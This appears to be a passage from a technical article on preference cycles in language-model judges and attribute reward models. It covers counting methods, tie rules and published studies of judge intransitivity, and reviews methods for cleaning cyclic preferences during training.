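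The weighted model assumes that the attributes have only overall quality in common. Cycles are rarer when attributes overlap, as helpfulness and correctness do in HelpSteer2. Suppose the second of three attributes gives the same ranking as the first half of the time and a random ranking otherwise. The chance of a cycle among three responses then halves to 2.8%, because two identical rankings always outvote the third, which rules out a cycle.

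Two attributes can conflict without causing a cycle. If brevity ranks the responses in exactly the opposite order to helpfulness, their votes cancel on every pair, and the combined ranking is the same as the honesty ranking. With three attributes, a cycle requires every two of them to rank some pairs of responses the same way and other pairs in opposite ways.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examines three conditions that rule out cycles. It studies benchmarks that rank language models on several metrics, but the conditions apply equally to attributes that rank responses.

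The best known is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black described in 1948. Rankings are single-peaked if the responses can be arranged in a line so that each attribute's ranking peaks at one position and falls with distance from it in either direction. Ordering the responses by length could produce such a line. Brevity would rank the shortest response highest, completeness the longest, and readability perhaps one in the middle.

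With an odd number of attributes, single-peaked rankings always give a consistent majority order. When the attributes' top-ranked responses are ordered along the line, the median one is the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority of attributes rank it above each other response. For any response to its right, this majority consists of the attributes whose top-ranked response is at the median or to its left. The same argument works for responses to its left. Removing the median response leaves a smaller set that is still single-peaked, so repeating the argument produces the full order.

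Group separability requires that any set of responses can be split into two groups so that each attribute ranks one group entirely above the other, though attributes may disagree about which group is better. It also guarantees a consistent order when the number of attributes is odd. The third condition, distance restriction, requires any two attributes to disagree about at most one pair of responses. It guarantees a consistent order whether the number of attributes is odd or even.

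For three responses, the first two conditions are easy to check by hand. The rankings are single-peaked if some response never comes last, and group-separable if some response never comes in the middle. Of the 216 possible combinations of rankings for three attributes, 168 are single-peaked. Responses A, B and C from the earlier example meet neither condition, because each comes first, second and last once.

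Gordienko and colleagues tested the conditions on HELM MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects and records each model's accuracy and efficiency. They treated each metric as a voter and compared many sets of models and metrics. The majority order was consistent in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same sizes.

The choice of metrics made a large difference. With three accuracy metrics, the order was consistent 100% of the time. Replacing one of them with an efficiency metric lowered this only to 99.94%, as expected if the two remaining accuracy metrics usually outvoted it. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics (running time and output length), it fell to 80.84%.

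This is indirect evidence about responses. A model's score on a subject averages over many questions, while a response's scores come from a single text, so differences between responses may be noisier. The four accuracy metrics were also versions of the same measure, differing mainly in how they treated extra text and formatting, which makes them more alike than helpfulness and honesty are.

A dataset can fail all three conditions and still have no cycle. On OpenML, another collection of benchmarks, only four of 80 datasets met any of the conditions, yet 40 had a consistent majority order, and another 21 had a model that beat all the others. A developer can use the conditions to understand why cycles are absent, but checking the majority votes directly is a better way to detect them.

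### Choosing responses that trade off attributes

Developers often filter responses before comparing them, which can raise the rate of cycles well above the rate for random rankings. A natural filter is to discard any response that another response beats on every attribute. Three responses cannot form a cycle if one beats another on every attribute, because the better one also wins the vote against anything the worse one beats. Discarding the worse one removes these groups, so cycles should be more common among the groups of three that remain.

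A developer might also ask a model for one very helpful response, one very honest response and one very brief response. If each succeeds, every response comes first on one attribute. For three attributes and three responses, with all the remaining combinations equally likely, the effect is:

| Condition on the responses | Combinations | Cyclic | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 216 | 12 | 5.6% |
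| No response loses to another on every attribute | 102 | 12 | 11.8% |
| Each response comes first on one attribute | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Each response comes first on one attribute and last on another | 12 | 12 | 100% |

An example from HELM MMLU shows why the third condition still allows a consistent order. On questions about human ageing, Gordienko and colleagues found that a different one of three GPT models came first on each metric (accuracy, running time and output length). One version of GPT-4 came first on length and second on the other two, so it beat each of the other models on two of the three metrics.

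Searching for cycles is another form of selection. When the researchers searched combinations of models and metrics, they found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, although most of the combinations they tested had a consistent order. An example of a cycle is therefore weak evidence of how common cycles are, and a rate measured on responses chosen for their differences will not apply to ordinary samples.

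### How strong a cycle can be

A cycle of n responses has n links, and one attribute's ranking can agree with at most n − 1 of them. The average share of votes for a link is therefore at most (n − 1)/n, so the weakest link's share can't be higher than that. The limit is two thirds for three responses, three quarters for four and nine tenths for ten. It also holds for weighted votes and averaged Bradley-Terry probabilities.

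The vote on A, B and C reaches the limit, with two thirds of the votes on every link. Other numbers of attributes can fall short of it because votes come in whole numbers. Five attributes can supply at most ten votes to the three links, so at least one link must be decided three to two. With seven attributes, at least one must be decided four to three. If a cycle of three responses has more than two thirds of the votes on every link, at least one attribute must have given inconsistent verdicts.

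A different limit applies when each response has a single score that varies at random. Intransitive dice are the standard example. Makhijani and Ugander describe a set of four by the statistician Bradley Efron:

- A: 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0
- B: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3
- C: 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2
- D: 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1

A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with probability 2/3. A similar cycle could occur if a judge scored each response again for every comparison and some responses' scores varied much more than others'.

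Makhijani and Ugander contrast the dice with their Gaussian majority vote model. This is a version of the random vote between three attributes that replaces the Bradley-Terry probabilities with normally distributed noise in the score differences. Suppose three responses have scores of (1, 3, −1), (−1, 1, 3) and (3, −1, 1). Each leads the next by two points on two attributes and trails by four on the third, and the last response leads the first in the same way. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, each response beats the next with a probability of about 95.5%. Doubling the scores raises this to almost 100%.

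The three limits on the weakest link are:

| What the number measures | 3 responses | 4 responses | As responses increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attributes that favour the winner | 2/3 | 3/4 | approaches 1 |
| Chance of the higher score, with independent random scores | 0.618 | 2/3 | approaches 3/4 |
| Chance of winning a noisy vote between three attributes | any value below 1 | any value below 1 | any value below 1 |

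A win probability of 95.5% is consistent with the two-thirds limit because it measures how reliably a response wins the vote, even if it always wins by two votes to one. A developer who repeats a noisy vote many times could therefore see a very stable cycle among responses that split the attributes almost evenly. The cycles in the Street Fighter data were much weaker. In the fitted model, the strongest cycle had a win probability of only 0.59 on its weakest link, which even three intransitive dice could match.

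## Measuring cycles in real model responses

A developer can measure how often their attributes produce cycles by sampling several responses to each prompt, comparing every pair and counting the cycles. The four studies described below are the closest evidence, but none of them has several attribute reward models vote on sampled responses. Three measure a single pairwise judge, and the fourth has metrics vote on whole language models. The cycle rates they report also depend heavily on how the researchers counted.

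### The procedure

The developer first samples N responses to each prompt from the policy, using the same settings as in practice, and removes exact duplicates, since they tie on every attribute. Responses from several models are a poor substitute for samples from one policy because they often differ more in quality, which makes cycles rarer.

The next step is to compare every pair. Attribute reward models only need to score each response once per attribute, and the pairwise results follow by arithmetic. A pairwise judge must be run on each pair in both orders, which takes N(N − 1) calls for N responses. Averaging the two probabilities for each pair cancels a fixed preference for the first or second position.

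The developer then needs a rule for ties, which turns each result into a win, a loss or a tie. The wins are the arrows of the preference graph. If there are no ties, the number of wins for each response is enough to count the cycles of three. Three responses that do not form a cycle always include exactly one that beats the other two. A response with w wins beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 groups of three, so the number of cyclic groups is

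N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all responses

With ties, this formula fails and the developer has to check each group of three directly. Longer cycles need a separate check, because four responses can form a cycle even when no three of them do. This happens when A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, but A ties with C and B ties with D. To test for cycles of any length, the developer can repeatedly remove any response that no remaining response beats. If some responses can't be removed this way, they contain a cycle.

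### Three ways to count

A developer can report the results in three ways:

- the share of groups of three that are cyclic
- the share of prompts with at least one cycle
- the share of prompts with no Condorcet winner

These can differ even for one prompt. In the earlier example, A, B and C form a cycle and D beats all three, so D has three wins and the others have one each. The formula gives 4 − 3 = 1 cyclic group out of four, or 25%. The prompt has both a cycle and a Condorcet winner, D.

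The OpenML results of Gordienko and colleagues show the same gap in real data. The majority vote failed to produce a full ranking on 50% of the datasets, but failed to produce a single winner on only 24%.

A developer also cannot infer the share of prompts with cycles from the share of cyclic groups. Ten responses to each of 100 prompts make 12,000 groups of three. Suppose 120 of them, or 1%, are cyclic. Ten responses can contain as many as 40 cyclic groups, so all 120 could come from just 3% of the prompts. They could also be spread across 100% of the prompts, with at least one in each.

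The number of responses matters too. The table gives the expected results for a judge that decides every comparison by flipping a coin:

| Responses per prompt | Cyclic groups of three | Prompts with a cycle | Prompts with no Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 25% | 88.3% | 68.8% |
| 8 | 25% | 99.98% | 93.8% |
| 10 | 25% | almost 100% | 98.0% |

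The first column of percentages stays the same as more responses are sampled because it averages over groups of three, and adding groups doesn't change what a typical group looks like. The share of prompts with a cycle cannot fall, because a new response never removes a cycle among the old ones. For the coin-flipping judge, this share equals 1 − N!/2^(N(N − 1)/2), since N! of the equally likely graphs have no cycles.

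The last column usually rises as well, because a Condorcet winner has to beat every response added to the sample. It equals 1 − N/2^(N − 1) for the coin-flipping judge. But it may not rise if a policy occasionally writes an outstanding response, because a larger sample is more likely to include one that beats everything else.

When three attributes rank four responses at random, 5.6% of groups of three responses are cyclic, 17.0% of prompts have a cycle, and 11.1% of prompts have no Condorcet winner. The rate for prompts is therefore hard to interpret without the number of responses per prompt, but a developer can compare the rate for groups of three across samples of different sizes.

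### How much the tie rule matters

The choice of tie rule can change a measured cycle rate by a factor of ten or more. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* using AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge normally compares each language model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model. They instead had a judge compare all three pairs of responses from three models to each prompt. The judge saw each pair twice in each order, and they averaged the results, treating an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

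Under averaged Bradley-Terry probabilities, response A beats B with probability 0.556, B beats C with 0.527 and C beats A with 0.513. The last probability falls inside the tie band, so A and C tie. This removes the cycle, but the preferences are still intransitive because A beats B and B beats C, yet A only ties with C.

Three comparisons that can each end in a win, a loss or a tie have 27 possible outcomes. Thirteen of these are consistent orders. Two are cycles, and the remaining twelve are inconsistent because of how the ties fall. Xu and colleagues count ties of this kind as violations along with cycles. Their results, with and without the band, are:

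| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with band | GPT-4-Turbo, no band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between first and second, and second and third | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Clear gap, then similar | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Similar, then clear gap | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All similar | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

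For GPT-4-Turbo and three similar models, these percentages correspond to 68 prompts with the band and 23 without it. Any cycle that has no ties with the band is also a cycle without it, so at least 45 of the 68 violations involve a tie. The rate also rises as the models become more alike, as expected if cycles mostly involve responses of similar quality.

GPT-3.5-Turbo shows that a poor judge can have a low cycle rate. The order of the responses affected its verdict in at least one of the three comparisons on over 96% of prompts. Averaging the two orders left most results close to one half, which the band counted as ties. Without the band, small remaining differences decided the comparisons. Xu and colleagues suggest that these differences came from other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer responses, which produce a consistent ranking without reflecting quality.

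They also propose a measure, Soft Non-Transitivity Deviation, that needs no tie rule. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A beating C should equal the log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of B beating C. For the averaged probabilities above, this predicts that A beats C with probability 0.58, but the actual probability is 0.49. The measure averages the distance between the predicted and actual results over the three pairs. GPT-4-Turbo scored between 0.11 and 0.14, and GPT-3.5-Turbo about 0.26, with or without the band. But a judge can deviate from the Bradley-Terry formula and still rank responses consistently, so the measure complements a count of cycles but cannot replace it.

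Letting a judge declare ties does not ensure that it will do so when two responses are equally good on the attribute. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave four judges pairs of responses that followed the same formatting instructions equally well but differed in style, and told the judges to assess only the formatting. The judges chose a tie in 2.4% to 7.3% of cases when they compared the responses, but gave both the same score in 84.6% to 93.2% when they scored each one separately. A comparison without a band may therefore record a winner where the attribute gives no reason to prefer either response.

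Breaking ties by an arbitrary rule can distort the results in the other direction. Single-peaked rankings rule out cycles when the number of metrics is odd. Gordienko and colleagues found such rankings on all 57 subjects in 40.9% of their combinations of models and metrics when they broke ties alphabetically, but in 30.3% when they broke ties randomly. The alphabetical rule probably created some of the agreement between metrics, because it puts tied models in the same order on every metric.

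### What changes a judge's rate

The instructions to the judge can matter as much as the judge itself. Xu and colleagues tried six versions with GPT-4-Turbo on the three similar models, keeping the responses the same. All the counts below use the tie band:

| Instructions | Prompts with intransitive verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Choose directly | 68 | 8.4% |
| Choose directly, with a checklist | 64 | 8.0% |
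| Reason first | 153 | 19.0% |
| Reason first, with a checklist | 177 | 22.0% |
| Reason first, ties allowed | 144 | 17.9% |
| Reason first, with a checklist, ties allowed | 193 | 24.0% |

Reasoning before the verdict more than doubled the number of cycles, even though it made the judge less sensitive to the order of the responses. The number of prompts on which all three verdicts stayed the same after swapping the responses rose from 217 to 301. A judge can therefore become more reliable on each pair while producing more cycles. Adding a checklist to the reasoning raised the number of cycles again, from 153 to 177. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out the judge's own criteria, which may conflict with the checklist.

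The order in which responses are shown still accounts for much of the inconsistency. When GPT-4-Turbo chose directly, 67 of the 68 intransitive cases were on prompts where swapping the responses changed at least one verdict. Averaging over both orders reduced the rate of intransitive cases by 17% to 44% compared with showing each pair in one random order. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging produced so many ties that the rate rose slightly.

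Tripathi and colleagues measured intransitivity on UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt. They used two sizes of Llama 3 as judges and asked for either an overall preference or a preference on instruction following alone:

| Judge | Overall | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.8% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | 6.0% |

Narrowing the question to one attribute lowered the rate of intransitivity by about a fifth for both judges, and the larger judge's rate was about 30% lower than the smaller one's. Neither change eliminated intransitivity. The researchers also name HelpSteer2 as a dataset for this experiment, but their table of rates covers only UltraFeedback. HelpSteer2 has two responses per prompt, which is too few for a cycle.

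The percentages are hard to interpret in absolute terms because they depend on what counts as a sample. Tripathi and colleagues record a case whenever A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C, and report the share of "samples" where this happens. For the coin-flipping judge, 25% of groups of three are cyclic. The rate is 12.5% of all groups if the labels A, B and C are fixed in advance and only this direction is checked, and 50% if only groups in which A beats B and B beats C are counted. Comparisons within the table are still informative as long as the researchers used the same method throughout.

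A developer might avoid cycles by asking the judge to rank several responses at once, but the resulting rankings can conflict with each other. In a separate experiment, Tripathi and colleagues had the same two judges rank responses A and B with a third response, then replaced the third with a different one. When the third response came last in the prompt, replacing it reversed the ranking of A and B in 10.5% of cases for the smaller judge and 7.1% for the larger. When it came first, the figures were 17.0% and 13.5%. These rates are about as high as the intransitivity rates, so asking for rankings seems to hide the inconsistency more than it reduces it.

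### Judging a checklist one item at a time

In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring attributes on samples from a single policy. They used 100 prompts from WildChecklists, a dataset of real user prompts, each with its own list of requirements written by a language model. They sampled N responses to each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had a larger model, Qwen3-14B, compare every pair.

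In one setup, the judge saw the whole checklist and gave one overall preference on a five-point scale. In the other, it saw one item at a time and gave a preference on that item alone. Zhang and colleagues averaged repeated verdicts over both orders, then calculated the share of prompts with a cycle and the share with no Condorcet winner.

With enough responses, cycles were frequent under both methods. Judging one item at a time lowered both shares but did not bring either to zero. This agrees with the lower rates for instruction following on UltraFeedback. Giving GPT-4-Turbo a checklist but still asking for one overall verdict hardly changed its rate, which suggests that the benefit comes from splitting up the verdict rather than listing the criteria.

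For the second method, Zhang and colleagues built a separate preference graph for each item on each prompt, calculated the two shares, and averaged them over items and prompts. Every cycle in these graphs therefore comes from inconsistent verdicts on one item. The experiment did not combine the items into one graph, so it does not measure how often a vote across items would produce cycles. Such a vote could add cycles even where each item has a consistent order, so the lower rate for single items is not evidence that voting would produce fewer cycles than one overall judge.

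Ties may also affect the comparison. Two responses will often meet a single requirement equally well, and if both tie for first place, neither is a Condorcet winner. The measurement's description gives no rule for ties, so some prompts without a winner may simply have had two equally good responses.

### Cycles between whole models

Averaging over many prompts can remove the cycles from a single judge's verdicts. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 language models on AlpacaEval and averaged its preferences for each pair of models. The averaged preferences had no cycles when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of responses in both orders. When it judged each pair only once, in a random order, there was at least one cycle: Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

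Even without cycles, the ranking of the models depended on which model was the baseline. Xu and colleagues ranked the models by their win rates against each of the 20 models in turn, and only 20% of the models had the same rank every time. On average, two of these rankings put 61% of the models in the same position.

This can happen without a cycle because win rates against different opponents need not fit one scale. Suppose X and Y both beat P and Q, but X has the higher win rate against P and Y has the higher win rate against Q. X then ranks first when P is the baseline, and Y ranks first when Q is. In the AlpacaEval data, GPT-4-Turbo had a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. From these two rates, the Bradley-Terry model predicts a win rate of 0.68 for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the actual rate was 0.72.

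The cycles that Gordienko and colleagues found come instead from the majority vote between metrics. One of them is on the formal logic questions in HELM MMLU:

| Model | Accuracy | Running time (seconds) | Output length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. GPT-3.5 leads GPT-4 by 0.08 seconds and 0.17 bytes, but its accuracy is 25 points lower. Most people choosing a model would not accept that trade, but a majority vote across attributes does not account for the size of each difference.

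As an alternative to voting, Gordienko and colleagues averaged each model's ranks across the metrics, which cannot produce a cycle. But on 44 of the 57 subjects, they found a case where adding another model reversed the order of two models already in the comparison.

### Why the rates are not comparable

The studies differ in almost every choice that affects a rate:

| Study | What the researchers compared | Source of the preferences | What they counted | Result |
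|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Several responses from one model | One judge, on a whole checklist or a single item | Prompts with a cycle, and prompts with no Condorcet winner | Lower for single items, but not zero |
| Xu and colleagues | One response from each of three models | One judge, overall | Prompts with a cycle or inconsistent ties | 4.0% to 8.5% for GPT-4-Turbo choosing directly |
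| Tripathi and colleagues | Responses in UltraFeedback | One judge, overall or on one attribute | Cases where A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C | 6.0% to 10.8% |
| Gordienko and colleagues | Whole language models | Majority vote between metrics | Subjects with at least one cycle in a search | 51 of 57 |

The last row counts the cycles that a search can find. The majority vote failed to give a consistent order in only 6.35% of all the combinations of subject, models and metrics that Gordienko and colleagues tested, which is closer to how often a developer would encounter a cycle without searching for one.

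The 6.35% is close to the rates for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3 70B, but this is a coincidence. The judges' rates may reflect both inconsistent verdicts and conflicts between the qualities that make up an overall judgement. Only the vote between metrics isolates the effect of combining attributes, because each metric gives every model a fixed score. However, it compares whole models rather than single responses.

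These results are also limited because the judges (GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 3) are several generations old. In both studies that compared judges, the stronger one generally had fewer violations. Current judges may well be more consistent, but that would not reduce the cycles that come from combining attributes.

A developer with three attribute reward models could measure those cycles directly and with little compute. Eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts require 24,000 scores and give 56,000 groups of three. The developer could then compare the share of groups that form cycles with the 5.6% expected from random rankings. A rougher version could use the existing UltraFeedback scores for three of the four attributes, although their five-point scale will produce many ties.

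Groups of three from the same prompt share responses, so the uncertainty depends more on the number of prompts than on the number of groups. Gordienko and colleagues calculate that if a property holds for all 57 subjects, its true rate could still be as low as 93.7% (95% confidence interval). By the same method, if no cycles are found on 100 prompts, the true rate could still be up to 3.7% of prompts. With 1,000 prompts, it could be up to 0.4%.

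## Telling a real trade-off from a noisy judge

The remedy for preference cycles depends on their cause, which developers can't tell from the cycle rate. If a judge chooses almost at random between similar responses, the developer can collect more verdicts or discard the contradictory ones. If the attributes really conflict, collecting more verdicts will only confirm the cycle, and discarding some will hide the trade-off. A judge can also make the same mistake every time, which produces stable cycles that don't reflect a trade-off.

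### Deleting the links that conflict

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, treat cycles mainly as random error. They argue that a judge's systematic preferences support each other, since A beating B and B beating C both suggest that A beats C. A random error contradicts the results around it, so it tends to end up in a cycle. Their method, Topological Consensus Rewards, uses this idea to clean up rewards during reinforcement learning:

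1. The policy writes several responses to a prompt and a judge compares every pair. Each win becomes an arrow in the preference graph, and ties add no arrow.
2. An algorithm puts the responses in order. It repeatedly moves a response with no remaining losses to the front, or one with no remaining wins to the back. If there is neither, it takes the response with the most wins minus losses and places it next from the front.
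3. The algorithm deletes every arrow that runs from a later response to an earlier one.
4. Each response's reward is its wins minus its losses among the remaining arrows. The training algorithm then rescales the rewards for each prompt to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

If the graph has no cycle, the method deletes nothing, because at every step some response has no remaining losses. If the graph has a cycle, the method approximates the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts.

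The argument assumes that the responses have a true ranking and that each verdict is correct with probability p, independently of the others. Suppose the judge wrongly orders two responses that are far apart in the ranking. Each response between them completes a cycle if the judge compares it correctly with both, which has probability p². A correct verdict joins a cycle only if another verdict is wrong, so it forms a cycle with any given third response with probability at most p(1 − p). The wrong verdict should therefore belong to about p/(1 − p) times as many cycles, or four times as many when p is 0.8. In simulations with 8 to 12 responses, 85% of the deleted verdicts were errors, compared with 20% of all verdicts.

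The argument is weaker for responses ranked next to each other. If a judge wrongly prefers the second-best response to the best, the result is still a consistent ranking, because no response lies between them to form a cycle. Random error also causes every cycle in the simulations, so they cannot show how many real cycles it causes.

With four responses per prompt from RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models and judges, Liu, Zhang and colleagues found cycles on 5.0% of prompts for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. If there are no ties, their noise model gives the chance of a cycle among four responses as

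1 − (1 − pq)(1 − 2pq)

where q = 1 − p is the error rate. Qwen3-32B, the judge they used for training, had a cycle rate of 6.7%, which corresponds to a random error rate of about 2.3%. Yet it disagreed with the dataset's preferred response in 14.3% of the comparisons it decided. Most of its errors were therefore probably either consistent or between close responses, where they seldom cause cycles. Deleting cycles would leave most of these errors in place.

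The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 user prompts with different ways of handling the cycles. The table gives scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, with standard deviations over five runs:

| Source of the reward | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| None (model before this training) | 49.1 ± 0.5 |
| Win rates, with cycles left in | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Cycles broken at random | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
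| Conflicting arrows reversed | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| HodgeRank (explained below) | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Topological Consensus Rewards | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

The method's gain over win rates is about twice its standard error, and its lead over HodgeRank could easily be noise. In a separate comparison with apparently the same model, judge and instructions, the method scored 51.8, so its score varied between experiments by nearly as much as the gain. But the method beat win rates with all four sets of judge instructions, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The gain was smallest with the instructions that produced the fewest cycles, as expected if removing cycles accounts for the gain.

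However, a gain from deleting arrows does not prove that the cycles were noise. The judge's main instructions gave weights to five criteria, from 30% for factual accuracy to 10% for handling ambiguity, so conflicts between the criteria may have caused some of the cycles. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove valid preferences when real intransitivity dominates.

### Removing cyclic data from a judge's training set

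Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, apply a similar idea to the data that developers use to train a judge. A large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compared responses from 14 language models, and a smaller model learned from its verdicts. Before training the smaller model, the researchers filtered the data as follows:

1. The large model compares each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts disagree, the pair counts as a tie.
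2. An algorithm finds each set of responses in which a chain of wins or ties leads from every response to every other. Graph theorists call such a set a strongly connected component.
3. Within each set, the algorithm ranks the responses by their number of wins, counting a tie as a win for both. It replaces the original results with the ones this ranking implies, and responses with equally many wins tie.
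4. The filter keeps only those original verdicts that agree with the new results.

Filtering kept about 80% of the data. To measure its effect, the researchers calculated the share of responses that belonged to a set of three or more in which at least one pair did not tie. For judges built on Qwen2.5-7B, this share was 64.3% after training on all the data and 50.5% after training on the filtered data. For Qwen2.5-Max itself, it was 68.0%.

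These figures are much higher than 5% to 9% partly because they count responses in sets that contain no cycle of wins. If A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C, all three responses count. Many of the ties come from verdicts that changed with the order of the responses. In these cases the new ranking often matches one of the two verdicts and the filter drops the other, so part of the improvement may come from reducing order bias.

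The filtered data made the judge much more consistent, but its agreement with human verdicts rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Yu and colleagues also recognise that some cycles reflect a real conflict. In their example, three responses trade off rigour, vividness and richness in the same pattern as A, B and C, but the filter treats such a cycle like noise.

### Testing for a single ranking

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that many inconsistent choices have structure that random error cannot explain. Their test relies on strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if A beats B and B beats C, each with probability at least one half, then A must beat C with at least the larger of those two probabilities.

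The condition holds whenever each option has one underlying score and a judge adds independent noise of the same kind to every score before picking the higher. The Bradley-Terry model is one example. The averaged probabilities for A, B and C violate the condition. A beats B 55.6% of the time, so it should beat C at least that often, but it beats C only 48.7% of the time.

The researchers asked seven open-weight language models to choose between pairs of items in four tasks. The models chose the funnier joke, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice, the larger city, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions. The test then had four steps:

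1. Calculate each item's average win rate against all the others and order the items by it.
2. For every three items in that order, measure how far the first item's win rate against the third falls short of the condition, and average the shortfalls.
3. Fit the best non-decreasing curve that predicts each pair's win rate from the gap between the two items' average win rates. This represents a single ranking with noise, without assuming a particular formula such as Bradley-Terry.
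4. Simulate 1,000 datasets from this curve, with as many comparisons as in the real data, and check how often their average shortfall is as large as the observed one.

The test rejected a single ranking in nearly all cases. To rule out effects of order and wording, the researchers repeated it separately for each of the eight combinations of instructions and order, and it still rejected a single ranking every time. The size of the effect varied widely, however. The table gives the median shortfall beyond what the simulations predicted, along with a second result that the next paragraph explains:

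| Model | Task | Excess shortfall | Effective number of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Moral dilemmas | 0.092 | 2.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Half-lives | 0.077 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Moral dilemmas | 0.033 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Jokes | 0.011 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | City populations | 0.0002 | 1.1 |

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model contains several consistent rankings and draws on one of them for each choice. A mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry rankings generally predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. The effective number of rankings in the table measures how evenly the mixture spreads its weight, and equals 1 when one ranking has all the weight.

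The two results don't always agree. OLMo 3 7B clearly violated the condition on half-lives, but fitting the mixture gave only one ranking. The violation may come from noise that is larger for some items than for others, rather than from several rankings. Such noise can produce cycles by itself, as with intransitive dice. The test does not account for this, because its curve treats every item alike. The researchers also note that they cannot separate a mixture of rankings from noise correlated across items.

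A stable pattern does not have to reflect a trade-off either. City populations have a correct order, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the most common one. The researchers call this structured confusion. A judge could be confused in the same way about a particular claim in a response, and repeating the comparison would not remove the error.

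The study is good evidence that language models' choices can depart from a single ranking in repeatable ways. It is weaker evidence about what causes cycles between responses, because none of the items were responses to a prompt.

### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have disagreed about human choices for similar reasons. In his 1969 study, Tversky had eight students choose between each pair of five gambles 20 times. Gambles with larger prizes had smaller chances of winning, and the chances of neighbouring gambles differed so little that someone using Tversky's threshold rule could choose in a cycle. Some students' majority choices did form cycles, and Tversky concluded that individuals can have intransitive preferences.

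Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if each choice follows a consistent ranking. They describe an adviser who meets her student at whichever of three places is closest to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and she prefers the first place to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each two thirds of the time. A judge who considered only helpfulness in a third of comparisons, only honesty in another third and only brevity in the rest would choose between A, B and C in the same way.

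They propose testing whether any mixture of consistent rankings could produce the choices. For three options this requires

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) + P(C beats A) ≤ 2

and the same for the reverse cycle. This is the two-thirds limit on the average link of a cycle, applied to one person's repeated choices. The adviser's choices add up to exactly 2, so they pass. A second adviser prefers A to B 90% of the time, B to C 90% of the time and A to C 70% of the time. Her majority choices have a consistent order, but the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, so no mixture of consistent rankings can explain them.

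In Tversky's data, six of the eight students exceeded such a limit, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount. Tversky had selected the eight from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 people they had not screened for cycles and added two more sets of gambles. Only two of the 54 resulting datasets, both from the same person, had significant violations, which is about as many as chance would produce.

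The number of cycles poorly predicted which datasets had significant violations. The two datasets with significant violations had 29 and 46 cyclic groups of three across the repeated choices, but twelve of the datasets without any had more than 29.

The critique does not prove that people's preferences are transitive. In simulations, the test detected 76.6% of violations, but the researchers drew these at random from all possible patterns of choice, so the test may miss a larger share of mild ones. They also report that four of twelve birds in another study had significant violations. Myung and colleagues (2005) compared several models statistically and favoured Tversky's conclusion, though Regenwetter and colleagues object that the comparison left out mixtures of rankings.

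For a developer, the two conditions rule out different things:

| Condition that fails | What the failure rules out | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong stochastic transitivity | One ranking with equal, independent noise | Several rankings, unequal noise or a consistent error |
| Sum of at most 2 around a cycle | Any mixture of consistent rankings | A judge that repeatedly gives inconsistent verdicts |

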